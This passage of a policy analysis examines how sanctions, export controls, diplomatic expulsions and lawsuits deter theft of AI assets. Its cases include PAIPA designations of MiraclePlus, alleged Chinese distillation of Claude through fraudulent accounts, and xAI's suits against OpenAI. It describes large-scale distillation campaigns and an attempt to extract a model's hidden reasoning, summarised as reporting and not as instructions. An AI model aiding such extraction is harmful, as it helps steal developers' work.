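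The sanctions can't have hurt Zhisuan much, because Ding's lawyers had already described it as defunct. MiraclePlus had far more to lose. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it out of the Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator. It has backed some of China's most promising startups, including the AI firm SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, which are both considering selling shares in Hong Kong.

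OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists for the three MiraclePlus funds the same five penalties that Operation Zero received. OFAC freezes their property under US jurisdiction, limits American banks' loans to them, stops their dollar payments and foreign-exchange dealings, and bars significant American investment in them. It did not choose the Entity List, which PAIPA also allows. Two of the funds have "RMB Fund" in their names, which suggests that they hold Chinese currency and may have few American assets to freeze. In that case, most of the harm would come from other investors and banks that no longer want to be associated with them.

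Penalizing an investor can deter theft because the investor has other businesses at stake. Suppose a fund expects to make $1 million from each startup it backs, and sanctions would cost it $50 million across its whole portfolio. If a founder's claims suggest a 1 per cent chance that his startup will bring sanctions on the fund, the expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, or half the expected gain. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the fund should turn him away. When Ding applied to MiraclePlus, he advertised his knowledge of Google's technology, the kind of claim that should make a careful investor ask questions.

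If many investors became careful, a thief who wanted to start a company with stolen files would have trouble raising money, and V, the value of the files to him, would fall. But he could still seek money from a local government or an investor who has no interest in dollars. Investors might also avoid anyone who has worked at an American AI company, since that is cheaper than investigating each founder, and honest engineers would then lose funding because of Ding's theft.

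The effect on startups that MiraclePlus already partly owns is uncertain. In the February case, the Treasury's freeze extended to companies in which the sanctioned parties held at least half the shares, and a seed investor usually holds much less. The Treasury gave American companies until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with the sanctioned entities other than Zhisuan, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

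China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It also denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

### The dispute over distillation

The US government has found it harder to decide how to punish distillation than how to punish the copying of files. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and kept switching its method of access to avoid detection, according to TechCentral. He also said it had used servers in Thailand with restricted Nvidia chips. Bessent's threat followed. Moonshot said K3's improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture, and Beijing accused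 Washington of "AI hegemonism".

The accusations grew in September, when the FBI and two other American agencies issued an advisory about six China-based firms' use of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories in eight months.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that operators in the largest campaign, whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba, exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July. Activity peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is up to about 850 per account per day, far more than most people would type. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of a less conspicuous method, in which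 they passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its responses as training data.

These numbers come from the company that says it was the victim, and they measure how much the accounts collected but not how much that improved anyone's model. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people who knew the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no specific commitments.

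Distillation is not illegal in itself. Developers widely use it, often on their own models, to make smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to train competing models, but a customer who ignores this restriction is breaking a contract, which is not the same as stealing a trade secret.

To call distillation trade-secret theft, a developer would need to show that the distiller took something secret and used improper means to get it. The fraudulent accounts help show improper means, since American law counts misrepresentation as improper. Secrecy is harder to show, because an ordinary answer is not secret from the customer who receives it. The developer would have a better case if the distiller had extracted something customers are not supposed to see, such as the reasoning a model produces before its answer. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to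 extract such hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA.

A distiller could still argue that it had only reverse-engineered a product, which trade-secret law allows. No court appears to have settled whether that argument holds for AI models. The government would have to take a position on it to impose PAIPA sanctions, because PAIPA applies only to trade secrets. Officials could avoid the question by using the Entity List, which doesn't require them to allege theft.

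No company appears to have been sanctioned under PAIPA or added to the Entity List for distillation by early December 2026. Neither round of PAIPA sanctions concerned distillation. The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. It then added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, because of a risk that they would divert advanced chips to forbidden users.

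The rule described no specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba said the company had never diverted restricted chips, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports. Alibaba may suspect that Washington was punishing it for distillation. But if it believes the official reason, the listing encourages it to be careful with chips but doesn't further discourage it from distilling Claude. Alibaba can also challenge such restrictions in court. In late October a judge blocked some of the restrictions that came with its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military.

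### Safeguards and computing limits

Some Chinese developers fell behind in November 2026. Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports this delay and also that safeguards had slowed Moonshot.

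Safeguards make theft harder but don't punish it, and they can shift it to other companies' models. As Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's.

A new Commerce Department rule could further delay Moonshot's releases. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses all of that access, it reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, which would delay its next flagship until around mid-2027.

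The rule doesn't penalise theft either, because it covers Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anyone's model. It gives Moonshot no reason to stop distilling, since the companies that rent it computing power would need a licence even if it stopped.

Restricting a firm's access to chips might even give it a reason to keep stealing. A developer with fewer chips gains more from any method that saves computing, and Reuters found that Chinese developers valued distillation partly because they could reuse the answer to one expensive question many times. The same reasoning applies to stolen algorithmic insights that reduce the computing needed for training. The incentive to steal weights is less clear, because a company short of chips would like to avoid training its own model but would also have trouble serving a large stolen one to many customers.

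General restrictions also weaken the threat of further penalties, because they leave less access to take away. Suppose access to American computing power is worth $500 million to a developer, and the US government threatens to end it if the developer steals. If a general rule has already removed $400 million of that value, the developer has only $100 million left to lose. The government could restore some of the threat by offering licences to companies that agree not to distil and revoking them if they do. The Commerce Department says it will review requests case by case, but it does not appear to have made refraining from distillation a condition.

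Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the safeguards to slow some Chinese developers sooner than the computing limits do. Developers use other models' outputs mostly to refine a model after its main training, so losing access to those outputs delays updates, while computing limits affect the long initial training of a new flagship model.

### Retaliation and the cost to American firms

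A government that penalizes a foreign company also has to consider how that company's government will respond. On 22 June 2026, China barred exports of dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses, to ten American firms. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the United States adding more Chinese companies to its list of alleged military suppliers. The ten firms included drone makers and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ban took effect the same day and also prohibited people in other countries from passing the Chinese items on to these firms.

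None of those firms had drawn up the American list. Likewise, if China retaliated for the sanctions over Google's secrets, it would probably hurt an American company that had nothing to do with Google. Companies that could be hurt this way have a reason to lobby against penalties, while the benefit of deterring future thefts is spread among developers that may never know they avoided one.

Fear of retaliation has affected American decisions. The Standard's article says that the Trump administration had delayed adding more than 100 approved companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other laboratories of distillation in February. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, thought the delay showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". The delay, reported in June,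 gave Chinese developers good reason to doubt Bessent's threat in July.

The administration was more willing to act in October and November, when it sanctioned MiraclePlus, restricted overseas computing and listed Alibaba's subsidiary. Beijing objected, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the computing rule took effect. This suggests that the trade truce leaves some room for penalties. It doesn't show how Beijing would react if the administration listed Alibaba itself or another company as important to China's economy.

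Penalties also deprive American suppliers of customers. A listing removes one buyer, whereas general controls can affect whole markets. The November rules also require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some buyers there presumably had no connection with China.

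The larger long-term drawback of the restrictions may be that they weaken the threat of future sanctions. Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to build systems from Chinese chips, and Chan thinks that the restrictions could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign pressure. Jinhua, by contrast, had no substitute for American equipment in 2018. Paul Triolo, the consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, being on the Entity List will harm a Chinese AI developer much less than it would today.

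## Expulsions of diplomats and closures of consulates

Expulsions fall on a foreign government's own staff, whereas sanctions and trade restrictions fall mostly on companies. In December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two Russian diplomats who it said worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to DW's *Netherlands expels 2 Russian diplomats for spying* (2020), one had built a network of sources in Dutch high-tech companies and had targeted firms working on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology. The Dutch security service, AIVD (2020), said some of the sources took money for information.

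### How an expulsion works

Diplomatic immunity usually rules out a trial, so the host government declares the diplomat "persona non grata", or unwelcome, and the sending government must then recall them. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host doesn't have to explain its decision, so an expulsion requires much less evidence than a conviction, and the host can keep secret how it identified the diplomat.

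The intelligence service loses a trained officer who had a good excuse to attend trade fairs and take engineers to lunch. It also loses contact, at least for a while, with the officer's sources, who may not trust a replacement or may fear that investigators are watching them. Posting the officer to another country may be difficult because the expelling country and its allies share the names of known spies.

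A government whose diplomats are expelled usually expels someone in return. For example, Russia expelled two Dutch diplomats in January 2021, according to DutchNews' *Russia expels two Dutch diplomats in retaliatory move* (2021).

### Britain in 1971

On 24 September 1971 Britain expelled or barred 105 Soviet diplomats and trade officials. They made up nearly a fifth of the 550 Soviet officials in the country, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in MuckRock's *A counterintelligence success years in the making*. *'Giving the Russians a Bloody Nose'* (2006) explains that Soviet spying in Britain had expanded during the 1960s and that Moscow had refused to respond to British protests about it. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told officials that the KGB gave high priority to scientific and technical secrets.

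Before the expulsions, the cabinet secretary asked whether the Soviets would make more use of "illegals", spies who live under false identities with no link to an embassy. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, replied that illegals were much harder to run and could not actively recruit sources themselves, according to Aspects of History's *Espionage In The UK*. Britain also capped the number of Soviet officials at the reduced level, so Moscow could not send replacements.

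Moscow responded mildly, expelling four members of the British embassy and barring ten former members from returning. British officials considered this the least it could do, according to the Military Intelligence Museum. The damage to the KGB extended beyond Britain. One of its officers in London, Oleg Lyalin, had recently defected, and it withdrew many officers from other European countries for fear that they had been identified too.

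The historian Christopher Andrew writes in *The later Cold War* that most Soviet agents in Britain were inactive for several years after the expulsions, and that the KGB had to ask Cuban and Eastern European services to help fill the gap. But the expulsions did not affect Geoffrey Prime, probably the KGB's most important British agent in the 1970s. Prime worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, until 1977. The KGB had recruited him in Berlin and met him only outside Britain.

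Soviet intelligence later made a limited recovery in Britain, where it seems to have succeeded mainly in stealing science and technology. Andrew adds that it had far fewer such successes in Britain than in the United States. So the expulsions apparently did lasting damage, but the Soviets recovered best in stealing technology.

### France in 1983

Vladimir Vetrov, the source known as Farewell, was an engineer and KGB officer who evaluated stolen Western technology. He began passing documents to French intelligence in 1981 and eventually supplied about 4,000. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) reports that the documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology abroad, and contained more than 100 leads on people it had recruited. The documents also showed that Line X had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what Moscow had requested.

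Western governments did not expel the officers immediately. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) recounts that some American officials wanted to expel them, but only after learning who their sources were. The documents listed the technology that Line X still wanted, so Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, suggested that the CIA make sure that Line X received faulty versions. Weiss says that the CIA then supplied flawed computer chips and misleading designs, and that the KGB never detected the scheme.

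France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. The Washington Times' *KGB mole aided Paris, book says* (1986) cites a French book's claim that information from the mole, Vetrov, let France do this "without reprisal". If so, Moscow may have worried about what else France could publish.

Weiss writes that the CIA's warnings to allied governments led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. In his view, Line X collapsed in Europe and the core of Soviet technology collection never recovered. He had helped plan the American response, so he had reason to rate it highly, and the public record suggests that the spying continued. The U.S. State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987) lists further expulsions from France in 1984 and 1986. In 1986 Italy and Sweden also expelled Soviet officials for industrial espionage,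 and Switzerland expelled one who was seeking information on computer technology.

These cases do not necessarily contradict Weiss. France suspected the four officials it expelled in 1986 of working for Soviet military intelligence, and Weiss says that some military officers had escaped exposure. The KGB's network could therefore have collapsed while the military intelligence network survived.

### Houston and Chengdu in 2020

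In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston "to protect American intellectual property" and Americans' private information. China said it had until that Friday to move its staff out, according to MPR News' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close* (2020). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the consulate a hub of spying and intellectual property theft. But The Intercept (2020) found that this explanation baffled many people in Houston, including some who knew about past investigations into the theft of research.

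The order to close the consulate came a day after the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Prosecutors said the hackers had worked from China (The Washington Times, 2020), so closing the consulate could not have stopped them.

Jeff Moon, a former American trade official, doubted that theft was the real reason for closing China's Houston consulate. He argued in WRAL's *US move to shut China's Houston consulate draws questions about political motives* (2020) that if it were, the government would have closed the San Francisco consulate, which covers Silicon Valley. Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun gave the Senate a long list of complaints, including China's treatment of American diplomats and journalists, according to Axios' *U.S. orders China's Houston consulate to close* (2020). A penalty for so many offences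 only weakly deters any one of them, because China had little reason to think it could have kept the consulate by stealing less.

A few days later, China ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, saying that staff there had endangered China's security and interests. The consulate had opened in 1985. Benarrous, Handley and Ramirez (2020) report that it appeared on a secret map of American surveillance sites leaked by Edward Snowden. Wang Lijun, a senior Chinese official, fled there in 2012 to escape his powerful boss. In an emergency, an official in Chengdu would find it much harder to reach the embassy in Beijing, more than 900 miles away.

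The Heritage Foundation's *Closure of China's Consulate in Houston Signals Continuing Decline in U.S.-China Relations* (2020) argued that the sudden closure would probably disrupt any spying run from the building. No public assessment appears to show how much spying was run from there or how long the closure reduced it. Chinese hacking continued after the closure, with the QTFY contractors reaching American government laboratories in 2024.

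### Disruption without deterrence

An expulsion can prevent thefts even if it deters nobody. Suppose an embassy has 20 intelligence officers who each obtain one secret a year, and the host country expels ten. If the sending country replaces them immediately but the new officers need two years to find sources, it loses 20 secrets in total. If the host caps the number of officials, as Britain did, so that the sending country cannot replace them, it loses ten secrets a year for as long as the cap lasts.

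The threat of expulsion deters the remaining officers only if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. Suppose an officer who approaches an AI researcher has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining a secret worth $50 million to the agency, and a 10 per cent chance of being expelled, which would cost the agency $5 million. The expected gain is $10 million and the expected loss is $0.5 million. An expulsion would have to cost the agency more than $100 million, over 20 times as much, to deter the approach.

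The Cold War record also suggests that expulsions cause large disruption but are a weak deterrent. France expelled Soviet officials in 1976, 1978 and 1980, then expelled another 47 in 1983. Britain expelled three more Soviet intelligence officers that year. Expulsion can also be a mild penalty for the officers themselves. Nikolay Chetverikov, one of the 47 expelled from France, joined a department of the Communist Party's Central Committee and in 1986 became head of the Soviet copyright agency.

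A list of expulsions leaves out any attempts that a service abandoned for fear of losing more people, because it includes only officers who carried on spying and whom the host chose to expel.

### Spying that needs no embassy

Hackers in Shanghai or Moscow don't need diplomats in San Francisco, and neither does an employee who uploads files to a personal account. An agency can also meet its sources in a third country, as the KGB did with Prime. Expulsions therefore threaten these thieves much less than they threatened the Soviet officers who depended on their embassies.

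Agencies can also send people without diplomatic cover. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of entering the country illegally from Mexico to spy on staff of a defence technology company in Palo Alto. Prosecutors say his handlers told him to sit in a coffee shop near the office and photograph employees' laptop screens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). An agent like this faces prison if caught, but Russia does not lose an embassy post.

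Expulsions still matter when an officer has to meet sources in person. In 1986 a KGB officer working at the United Nations in New York, Gennadiy Zakharov, paid an informant thousands of dollars for information on robotics, computers and artificial intelligence. A more recent case in Japan shows why a service might still use in-person meetings. Police there suspect that an SVR officer at Russia's trade mission met an employee of a machine-tool manufacturer about ten times and gave him meals and roughly 700,000 yen in cash. The Nation's *Ex-Russian official referred to prosecutors in Japan* reports that the officer first approached the employee by asking for directions. The two arranged each meeting at the previous one, apparently to avoid phone calls and emails, and police suspect that the employee passed on some of the secrets only by word of mouth.

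No monitoring software would have recorded those conversations. If an AI researcher revealed algorithmic insights this way, removing the officer asking the questions might be one of the few ways to stop the theft. This would probably help most in the few cities where leading AI developers have offices.

### Why governments hesitate

The host usually loses some of its own diplomats and spies in return. After a senior KGB officer defected to Britain in 1985, Britain and the Soviet Union expelled each other's officials in several rounds. British officials feared that relations could collapse just as the Cold War was beginning to thaw, according to the Associated Press' *UK Files Reveal Fears Over Soviet Spy Fallout*. The ambassador in Moscow, Bryan Cartledge, advised London never to "engage in a pissing match with a skunk", because the skunk has natural advantages.

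The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar quarrel in 1986. In September, the United States ordered 25 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations to leave. The Soviet Union expelled five American diplomats on 19 October, and two days later the United States expelled five Soviets in return and ordered out another 50 to make the two countries' missions equal in size. Expulsions do not always stop talks between leaders, since President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, after the September order. But they can make everyday diplomacy much harder. Russia now requires most British diplomats to give notice before travelling more than 120 kilometres, and warns its citizens not to meet them, according to Reuters' *Russia expels British diplomat for alleged economic espionage* (2026).

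A host country can try to limit retaliation in advance. In 2020 the United States decided not to reopen its consulate in Wuhan, which it had closed because of COVID-19. In The Christian Science Monitor's *What closing a Chinese consulate means for US-China relations*, an American official said this might soften China's reaction to the order to close its Houston consulate, but China still closed the American consulate in Chengdu.

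Once a host expels a known spy, it can no longer follow that officer to find sources, or supply the officer with false information as the CIA did with Line X. It also has to identify the replacement from scratch. An expulsion may also prompt the sender to investigate how the host caught its officer. In April 1983 Michael Bettaney, a disaffected MI5 officer, put a letter through the door of the KGB's London chief explaining how Britain had caught three recently expelled Soviets. The chief suspected a trick and ignored it.

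### Cases since 2025

No government appears to have publicly expelled a diplomat for stealing AI or chip secrets since the start of 2025. Governments may have expelled some secretly, because many prefer not to announce expulsions. Officers also leave before anyone expels them. The SVR officer in the Japanese case went home in March 2025, ten months before police sent the case to prosecutors. According to News On Japan's *Russian 'Spy' Flees Japan*, a Russian military intelligence officer posing as an Aeroflot employee in Tokyo left in July 2026 after *The New York Times* reported that he was overseeing the smuggling of advanced technology.

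In March 2026, Russia expelled a British diplomat for alleged economic espionage. He was the 16th in two years, according to Russian state television. He was accused of seeking information about the Russian economy, not technology, and Britain called the accusations baseless. A host country doesn't have to prove its case, so it can also expel people who have done nothing wrong.

Most of the recent Chinese activity that Western officials describe would be hard to punish by expelling diplomats. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that a team inside China's Ministry of State Security helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips and collects intelligence on the industry. American officials believe the ministry also worked with Alice Huang, a businesswoman, to spy on Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, which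 China denies. Alice Huang reportedly worked for a company in Singapore and held no known diplomatic post.

Washington could still have expelled Chinese diplomats in protest. But the allegations became public on 6 November, less than two weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, said the affair was a reminder to stay diligent but would not undermine contacts with Beijing, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Affair Calls for Diligence, Work With China Continues* (2026). He expected the two presidents could meet up to five times within 15 months.

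## How the costs differ among states, criminals, rival firms and insiders

Expelling diplomats can hurt an intelligence service, but not a criminal gang or an engineer who takes files to a competitor. The table below compares what each kind of attacker could lose after a detected theft of AI assets. The ratings are rough judgements from past cases, because nobody has measured these losses on a common scale.

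| Attacker | Operational loss | Prison | Sanctions and trade restrictions | Diplomatic harm | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Medium: many spare exploits, but few sources inside any one developer | Low: officers can stay at home | Medium to high: its companies need foreign chips, banks and customers | Medium: a quarrel could end a trade truce it values | Medium: foreign firms may avoid joint ventures |
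| Russia and North Korea | Medium: exploits and sources are still hard to replace | Low: neither hands over its hackers | Low: most economic ties have already gone | Low: relations are already bad | Low: both are notorious for hacking |
| Allies of the victim's country | Medium: a scandal can close a whole unit | Low for officers, high for their sources | Low: governments rarely sanction allies | High: they could lose shared intelligence | High: their influence depends on trust |
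| Criminals | Low to medium: many rely on trickery and old flaws | Low in a safe haven, high elsewhere | Medium: victims may be unable to pay them legally | None | Low: notoriety can frighten victims into paying |
| Rival firms in the same country | Low: they can hire people instead of hacking | Low to medium: prosecutors must prove what managers knew | Low: courts impose injunctions and damages instead | None | Medium to high: they need staff, partners and investors |
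| Insiders | High: they lose their access for good | High: they live within reach of the police | Low, unless they start a company abroad | None | High: few developers would hire them again |

### States with different amounts to lose

China has more to lose from sanctions than Russia or North Korea because its companies still sell abroad, borrow in dollars and buy foreign chips. However, its power to retaliate makes the threat of sanctions less believable.

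Russia has already lost much of what sanctions for stealing an AI model could take away. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut several large Russian banks off from the main international payment-messaging network, and banned exports of advanced chips to Russia.

Suppose a state gains $100 billion a year from trade with the victim and its allies, and each round of sanctions removes half of what is left. The first round costs the state $50 billion a year and the fifth only about $3 billion. The real decline may be less smooth, because governments often leave the trade they would miss themselves, such as oil and gas, until last. A late round can therefore still do a lot of damage, but the thief knows the victim has been reluctant to impose it.

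Sanctions can also make theft more attractive. North Korea can earn little foreign currency legally, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on hacking, or roughly $400 million to $800 million. Losing its exploits may hurt such a state more than another sanction would. If it were negotiating for sanctions relief, it would also risk the victim breaking off the talks.

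An ally that steals AI assets risks losing trade, intelligence sharing and perhaps military protection. In 1985 the United States arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who was selling secrets to Lakam, an Israeli unit that collected scientific and technical intelligence. Israel apologized and disbanded the unit, and the alliance survived. The United States also needed Israel's cooperation, so it could not take away everything Israel stood to lose. An ally probably also has less to gain from stealing a model, because it may be able to buy access or ask for it.

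A developer's own government faces even fewer of these costs, since it can't expel its own diplomats and is very unlikely to sanction itself. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have operated against domestic targets.

### One penalty and three attackers

The rule for the attacker's decision shows how the same penalty can deter one thief but not another. Suppose three attackers want the weights of the same model: an AI company that sells abroad, an agency of a heavily sanctioned state, and an employee of the model's developer. The US government announces that anyone it publicly blames for the theft will lose access to American banks, chips and customers. All figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

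| | AI company that sells abroad | Agency of a heavily sanctioned state | Employee of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value of the weights (V) | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| Expected gain (pV) | 100 | 150 | 4 |
| Money and operational loss (m + u) | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Chance of suffering the penalties (q) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Existing penalties (S) | 100 | 50 | 8 |
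| Expected cost before the announcement | 40 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Extra harm from the new sanctions | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Expected cost after the announcement | 120 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Decision after the announcement | Stops | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Before the new sanctions are announced, the company, the agency and the employee would all go ahead with the theft. The sanctions raise the company's penalties from $100 million to $500 million, so its expected cost becomes $20 million + 0.2 × $500 million = $120 million, which is more than it expects to gain. The agency's expected cost rises by only $4 million. The employee has no foreign business to lose and worries instead about prison and a ruined career.

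Suppose the developer improves its monitoring instead, making each attacker 50 per cent more likely to suffer the existing penalties. The employee's expected cost rises to 0.6 × $8 million = $4.8 million, so the employee stops. The company and the agency still go ahead, because their expected costs are only $50 million and $65 million. To stop the agency, the developer would have to cut its chance of success from 30 per cent to below about 13 per cent, even with the new sanctions.

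A government that wants to stop all three kinds of attacker therefore can't rely on one penalty, or assume that a penalty has failed just because one kind ignored it.

### Criminals and safe havens

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and its police have generally tolerated gangs that leave Russian targets alone. In November 2021 the United States announced charges against two men over attacks with REvil, a type of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, after he travelled to Poland, and an American judge later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Investigators believed that Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian, was in Russia, and American authorities seized $6.1 million that they linked to him but could not arrest him.

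Criminals have a safe haven only as long as the government finds it useful to shelter them. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 alleged REvil members, saying that it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia's invasion of Ukraine the next month ended most such cooperation. Criminals who shelter in Russia therefore have little to fear from American police, but the Russian government may use them to bargain with other countries.

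Sanctions can hurt criminals even in their home countries by making it legally risky for victims to pay them. After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, American companies risked breaking the law if they paid it. The gang began using differently named ransomware, apparently to hide who would get the money. Similarly, if a sanctioned gang threatened to publish a developer's weights, the developer might not be able to pay legally. But the gang could still try to sell the weights to a state that ignores American sanctions.

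The Lapsus$ group had no such protection. Its members, who included teenagers in Britain, stole source code from Microsoft and Samsung and internal data from the chip designer Nvidia in early 2022. They mostly tricked employees or bought passwords, and they advertised on the messaging app Telegram for insiders who would sell them access. They therefore had few rare exploits to lose if they were discovered. They also published much of what they took. They wanted more than money, since they demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards.

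British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in March 2022. One member, Arion Kurtaj, broke into the game developer Rockstar while he was on bail and living in a hotel, and leaked clips of the unreleased *Grand Theft Auto VI*. In December 2023 a judge ordered his indefinite detention in a secure hospital. A 17-year-old accomplice received a youth rehabilitation order.

Police could easily reach members of Lapsus$, but the risk of arrest didn't deter them from stealing from some of the world's largest technology companies. Teenagers looking for attention may not weigh penalties as carefully as a company would. A group like Lapsus$ could be especially harmful to an AI developer because it might put a model's weights online, and arresting its members would not undo the leak.

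### Rival firms and xAI's lawsuits

A company that steals from a competitor in its own country mainly risks lawsuits, prosecution and damage to its reputation. xAI sued a former engineer and OpenAI, which had offered him a job, and the two cases have gone very differently so far.

xAI sued the engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes the company's claims. Li had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares. xAI also said that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Li has denied wrongdoing.

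Judge Rita Lin imposed restrictions on Li within days, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts, with their passwords, for a search lasting up to 14 days. He had to answer written questions under oath within a week and testify within ten days. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff or customers, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted.

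OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, according to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026).

xAI sued OpenAI that September. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI in the summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account, and that another engineer had copied source code and a recording of a meeting with Musk. Both had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter.

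Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She had set out her reasoning in the court's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). Under federal law, a company misappropriates a trade secret in any of three ways:

- It acquires the secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly.
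- It discloses the secret without the owner's consent.
- It uses the secret without the owner's consent.

A company can also be liable if an employee uses a stolen secret at work at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company has forbidden the use. But xAI had not shown that OpenAI or any of its new employees had used the files. Lin worried that if taking files before starting a job were enough to make the new employer liable, a company could be sued whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had done so.

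Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in March Lin refused to give xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence. xAI filed an amended complaint that focused on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June and wrote that asking candidates about their previous work was routine, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). xAI gave notice of an appeal in July. Its separate case against Li was still active in June.

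The restraining order protected xAI's secrets but weakened its case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work there, xAI could not argue that he had used its code on OpenAI's behalf. A victim may have to choose between stopping a leak early and penalizing the company that would have benefited from it. Most AI developers would presumably choose to stop the leak.

Discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony, could deter a guilty company more than damages would. Mondaq notes that outsiders may be barely able to tell whether a model or training system includes a particular piece of stolen code. A search of the rival's systems could settle the question, but a plaintiff usually has to allege specific facts to get one. A company that is careful about what its recruiters write down may therefore never have to show its code to a competitor.

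Legal discovery can embarrass a company that has stolen nothing. Another of Musk's lawsuits, over OpenAI's original charitable mission, went to trial in spring 2026. OpenAI won, but the trial made public the journals of its co-founder Greg Brockman, who had described the nonprofit mission as "a lie". According to The Next Web, this could complicate OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

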